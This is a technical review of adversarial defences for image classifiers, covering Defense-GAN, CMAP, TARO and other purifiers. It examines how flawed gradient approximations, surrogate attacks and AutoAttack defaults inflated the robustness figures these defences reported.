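Jalal and colleagues used the same pairs to train a better classifier. They started from a digit classifier trained on PGD attacks, found 50 pairs of similar generated digits with different labels, and used them to adjust the classifier. They then resumed PGD training for five epochs and repeated the cycle about ten times.

The table gives accuracy on MNIST test digits under a 40-step white-box PGD attack. TRADES was the best earlier training method in the comparison. All three classifiers were trained with an ℓ2 bound of 1.5.

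| ℓ2 bound of the attack | PGD training | TRADES | Training with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 89.93 | 91.88 | 96.26 |
| 2.5 | 76.09 | 69.59 | 95.21 |

They suggest that the pairs help because ordinary PGD training runs out of useful examples. It can reach 100 percent robust accuracy on the training digits while accuracy on test digits stays near 90 percent. Generated pairs give the classifier more errors to correct, and these errors are not tied to any training digit.

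This method has its own form of overfitting. With too many pairs, the classifier learned artefacts of the generator and could end up guessing at random. The figures in the table also come only from PGD. Accuracy falls by only 1 point when the bound rises from 1.5 to 2.5, so the result is worth checking with a gradient-free attack.

On faces, the same kind of training lowered the share of valid pairs with different labels from 57 to 22 percent, while accuracy on unattacked faces stayed at 97 percent. The training makes the classifier more robust but does not fix the latent search. The classifier is more likely to label an image in the generator's range correctly, whether or not the image was reconstructed first.

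### Nine other test-time defences

Other defences have had problems similar to those with Defense-GAN's white-box results. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine defences that run an iterative procedure for each input. They did not include Defense-GAN, but seven of the nine also purify the input image. All nine were less robust than originally reported, and four made an already robust classifier worse.

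The table lists results for five of the purifiers on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255. The fourth column shows the accuracy of the same classifier without the defence, and the last shows the computation time relative to that classifier.

| Defence | Reported | Re-tested | Without the defence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP, repeated denoising | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |
| Purification by a self-supervised loss | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
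| Purification by a contrastive loss | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| AID-Purifier, guided by an attack detector | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Anti-adversary | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |

The original evaluations failed for different reasons. ADP's evaluation used BPDA with the identity, although the purifier consists of ordinary network passes whose gradients an attacker can compute. For the self-supervised purifier, the final image alone gave a weak gradient, and Croce and colleagues got a much stronger one by including the intermediate images. The anti-adversary method moves an image towards whatever label the classifier already gives it, so it can hardly correct a wrong one. It made the classifier so confident that attacks relying on the classifier's scores failed, but an attack that used only labels did equally well with and without the defence.

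AutoAttack inflated other scores because, by default, it returns the original image when it cannot fool a classifier. If researchers run it on one model and test the results on another, many of the "attacked" images may be clean. One defence scored 60.9 percent in such a test. When Croce and colleagues instead used perturbations that always maximised the loss, its accuracy fell to 52.2 percent, slightly below the undefended classifier's 53.9 percent.

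Croce and colleagues recommend combining several attacks, including some that need no gradients, and checking that an attack designed for the defence beats those that ignore it. RobustBench avoids the difficulty of evaluating such defences by excluding models that optimise during inference, including Defense-GAN. Croce and colleagues still consider test-time defences promising. ADP kept 33.7 percent accuracy under a better attack, although its classifier has no robustness of its own, which shows that purification still gave some protection.

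### CMAP's main results

CMAP's main CIFAR-10 scores were 74.6 percent under ℓ∞ PGD with EOT and 78.7 percent under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues averaged these scores over three runs on 500 randomly chosen images, a sample small enough that the choice of images alone can move a score by about 4 points either way.

Neither attack used gradients through CMAP's search. PGD took 200 steps and averaged 20 random draws at each, so using those gradients would require 4,000 complete searches per image. At 35 seconds per search, that is about 39 hours per image, not counting backpropagation. Testing 500 images one after another on one processor would take more than two years.

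Zhang and colleagues therefore used a surrogate, following *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), which also introduced the purifier GNSP. The surrogate adds noise to the image, removes it with a diffusion process, and supplies the gradient of that process. DiffPure and GNSP work in a similar way, so this gradient should be useful for attacking them. CMAP instead starts from noise unrelated to the image and searches for a match.

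The mismatch makes CMAP's lead over the other purifiers hard to interpret. Under PGD with EOT, CMAP beats GNSP, the next best purifier, by 18.7 points, but the attacker had a much better approximation of GNSP. The approximation can matter a lot. DiffPure's accuracy was 82.3 percent under BPDA and 48.3 percent under PGD with the surrogate, while CMAP's was 83.5 and 74.6 percent. CMAP's smaller difference could mean that it is more robust or that the surrogate is less useful for attacking it.

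In CMAP, the attacked image is the target of every update, so a perturbation directly influences the latent search. The term 2ηJᵀ in the formula for S represents this influence. Zhang and colleagues argue instead that CMAP is inherently difficult for gradient attacks because perturbations "cannot directly influence the latent space optimization". If a program treats each update's gradient as a constant, it drops the 2ηJᵀ term along with the second derivatives. S starts at zero, so it would then stay at zero and the attacker would receive no gradient. The program would cause this, and the perturbation would still affect the reconstruction.

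### The choice of surrogate

The surrogate has a setting for how much noise it adds before denoising. Zhang and colleagues tried five values of this setting on CIFAR-10 and measured how often PGD fooled the classifier alone and how often it fooled CMAP and the classifier together.

| Noise setting | Fooled the classifier alone | Fooled CMAP and classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.2 | 99.2% | 16.6% |
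| 0.3 | 94.4% | 23.8% |
| 0.4 | 28.8% | 28.0% |
| 0.5 | 5.4% | 21.2% |

The perturbations that work best against CMAP work poorly against the classifier alone. With more noise, the surrogate's gradient probably points towards coarser changes, which purification is less likely to remove.

The main results use a setting of 0.3, which Zhang and colleagues chose to balance the two success rates. Only the success rate against the complete defence measures CMAP's robustness, and it was about 4 points higher at 0.4. On ImageNet-100, 0.4 was also slightly better, at 59.8 percent against 57.8 percent. The same surrogate could therefore have produced lower PGD accuracies than those reported. Counting an image as robust only if it survived every setting could lower these accuracies further.

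### Why AutoAttack looks weaker than PGD

AutoAttack includes two improved versions of PGD, so it should normally reduce accuracy more than plain PGD does. In the CMAP experiments on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it did so for an adversarially trained classifier but not for any of the purifiers.

| Defence | PGD with EOT | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 66.0 | 63.4 |
| ADP | 33.5 | 59.5 |
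| FreqPure | 45.0 | 70.8 |
| DiffPure | 48.3 | 64.9 |
| GNSP | 55.9 | 70.4 |
| CMAP | 74.6 | 78.7 |

*DiffAttack* (2023), an attack on diffusion purifiers, attributes AutoAttack's failure against such defences to vanishing or exploding gradients, memory use and randomness. By default, AutoAttack also returns the clean image when an attack fails, which might add to the effect here if the software kept that default. The PGD column is therefore more informative for purifiers.

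The problem is clearer at a larger bound. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the ℓ∞ bound from 8/255 to 16/255, CMAP's accuracy fell by 10 points under PGD but rose from 78.7 to 80.7 percent under AutoAttack. The rise is within the variation between runs. But the best possible attack cannot get weaker at 16/255, because every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is still allowed, so AutoAttack evidently did not benefit from the larger bound. The same change lowered DiffPure's accuracy under AutoAttack from 64.9 to 21.4 percent, as one would expect if the surrogate suits DiffPure better.

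### CMAP's tailored attack

Zhang and colleagues also designed an attack specifically for CMAP. It adjusts latent vectors using CMAP's own objective, including the penalty on their mean and spread, plus a term that rewards misclassification. The attack produces K versions of each clean image and succeeds if any of them fools the complete defence. The table compares accuracy under this attack with accuracy under generic PGD.

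| Dataset and bound | PGD with EOT | Tailored attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 74.6 | 68 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 84.0 | 73 |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 39.9 | 47 |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ2 0.5 | 54.7 | 53 |

The tailored attack is stronger than the generic one on CIFAR-10, particularly under the ℓ2 bound. Part of that advantage may come from having K attempts per image, since CMAP is random and sometimes mislabels even a clean image. On ImageNet-100, the tailored attack is 7 points weaker than the generic one under the ℓ∞ bound, so an informed attacker could clearly do better there. The lowest known accuracies under the ℓ∞ attacks are 68 percent on CIFAR-10 and 39.9 percent on ImageNet-100.

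The results for the tailored attacks are all whole percentages, which suggests that they come from as few as 100 images. If so, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way.

Like the attack with which Jalal and colleagues broke Defense-GAN, the attack on CMAP searches the generator's latent space for images that the classifier mislabels. Jalal and colleagues looked for generated images that already lay within the distance bound, whereas the attack on CMAP generates an image and then changes its pixels to bring it within the bound.

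That last step probably matters a great deal. CMAP's CIFAR-10 reconstructions typically lie about three times as far from the clean images as the ℓ∞ bound allows. If the attacker's generated images are similarly far away, the step has to remove most of their difference from the clean image. The generator may then no longer be able to produce the submitted image easily, and even a perfect search might not return it unchanged.

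The misclassification term also uses only the label the submitted image gets before CMAP purifies it, so the attack never optimises CMAP's final label. Raising the weight of this term twentyfold on CIFAR-10 changed accuracy by only 3 points under the ℓ∞ bound, so tuning the weight doesn't solve the problem.

Zhang and colleagues observe that the attack first pushes the latent vectors away from their usual distribution and the penalty then pulls them back. They credit the penalty for much of CMAP's robustness. But they also kept the penalty in the attacker's objective, where it limits what the attacker can try. They acknowledge that standard attacks may not fully exploit how CMAP works, and leave more white-box attacks on generator-based purifiers to future work. Attacking a shortened version of the search with exact gradients would be a useful test, because it would take a manageable amount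 of computation and show how much the surrogate misses.

### What happens when an evaluation drops second derivatives

TARO adjusts the image rather than a latent vector, but its loop causes a similar problem for an attacker. Wesego and Rooshenas examined this problem in detail.

For plain gradient descent on an image, the derivative of the final image with respect to the starting one is a product of factors I − ηH, one for each step. If a program treats the inner gradients as constants, every H disappears and the product becomes the identity. The attacker then computes gradients as if the purifier passed perturbations through unchanged, as in the simplest form of BPDA. In a latent search from a random start, the same shortcut gives a derivative of zero, so the attacker doesn't get even that crude approximation.

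PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, treats inner gradients as constants by default, so an evaluator can make this mistake without noticing. Averaging over more random draws does not help, because the same part of the gradient is missing from each draw.

Wesego and Rooshenas measured the effect on CLIPure, a defence that optimises an image's representation using CLIP. Its two versions had reported accuracies of 91.1 and 88.0 percent on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. When they restored the derivatives missing from the attack's gradient and ran it again, both accuracies fell to 0.0 percent. A defence can therefore score highly when the gradient is incomplete and still fail when it is complete. They stress that this does not make every defence with an inner optimisation ineffective.

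Their main results for TARO also rely on a one-step approximation of the gradient through the purifier. They checked several methods with AutoAttack and gradients through the full optimisation, on 128 images. Score-Opt in the table is an earlier purifier that adjusts an image to suit a diffusion model.

| Method | PGD, approximate gradient | AutoAttack, full optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Score-Opt | 65.0 | 74.2 |
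| AAOpt | 85.1 | 85.5 |
| TARO | 88.3 | 71.1 |
| TARO with attack model | 86.9 | 87.5 |

TARO without an attack model scores 17 points lower in the second test. With 128 images, chance could account for about 8 of those points, so the second test is most likely harder for TARO. The fuller gradient may not be the only reason, because the attack also changed. Score-Opt scored 9 points higher in the second test, so AutoAttack with full gradients is not always the stronger attack. Running the same attack with both kinds of gradient on the same images would separate the effect of the gradient from that of the attack.

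TARO also treats its denoised target as fixed during each update, which could block gradients. Wesego and Rooshenas removed this feature, and accuracy under PGD fell only from 88.3 to 86.5 percent. They conclude that TARO's robustness does not come from broken gradients. The 71.1 percent is a reason for caution, because the PGD check appears to use the same one-step approximation as the main results.

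### Coarse perturbations

Besides using better gradients, an attacker can strengthen an attack by changing the kind of perturbation, as *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2025) does. According to Wesego and Rooshenas, it uses low-frequency changes, which vary slowly across the picture, and limits them by perceptual similarity measures such as LPIPS instead of a norm bound. Such changes resemble natural variation between photographs, so a denoiser is unlikely to remove them.

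In Wesego and Rooshenas's tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 0.0 percent with both a version of DiffPure and a simpler one-step denoiser. It was 85.4 percent with AAOpt and 90.1 percent with TARO using an attack model. The tests used only 64 images because the attack takes so long to run, and the results are averages over three trials. The perturbations that broke DiffPure did less harm to AAOpt and TARO than direct attacks did, leaving accuracy at 93.2 and 94.7 percent.

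Coarse perturbations could be a serious problem for latent search. If the search matches coarse patterns first, as Wang and colleagues found with a diffusion model, it would copy a coarse perturbation along with the picture's outlines and colours. Early stopping and a latent penalty would then remove little of it. CMAP's published tests use ℓ∞ and ℓ2 bounds and do not examine coarse perturbations separately.
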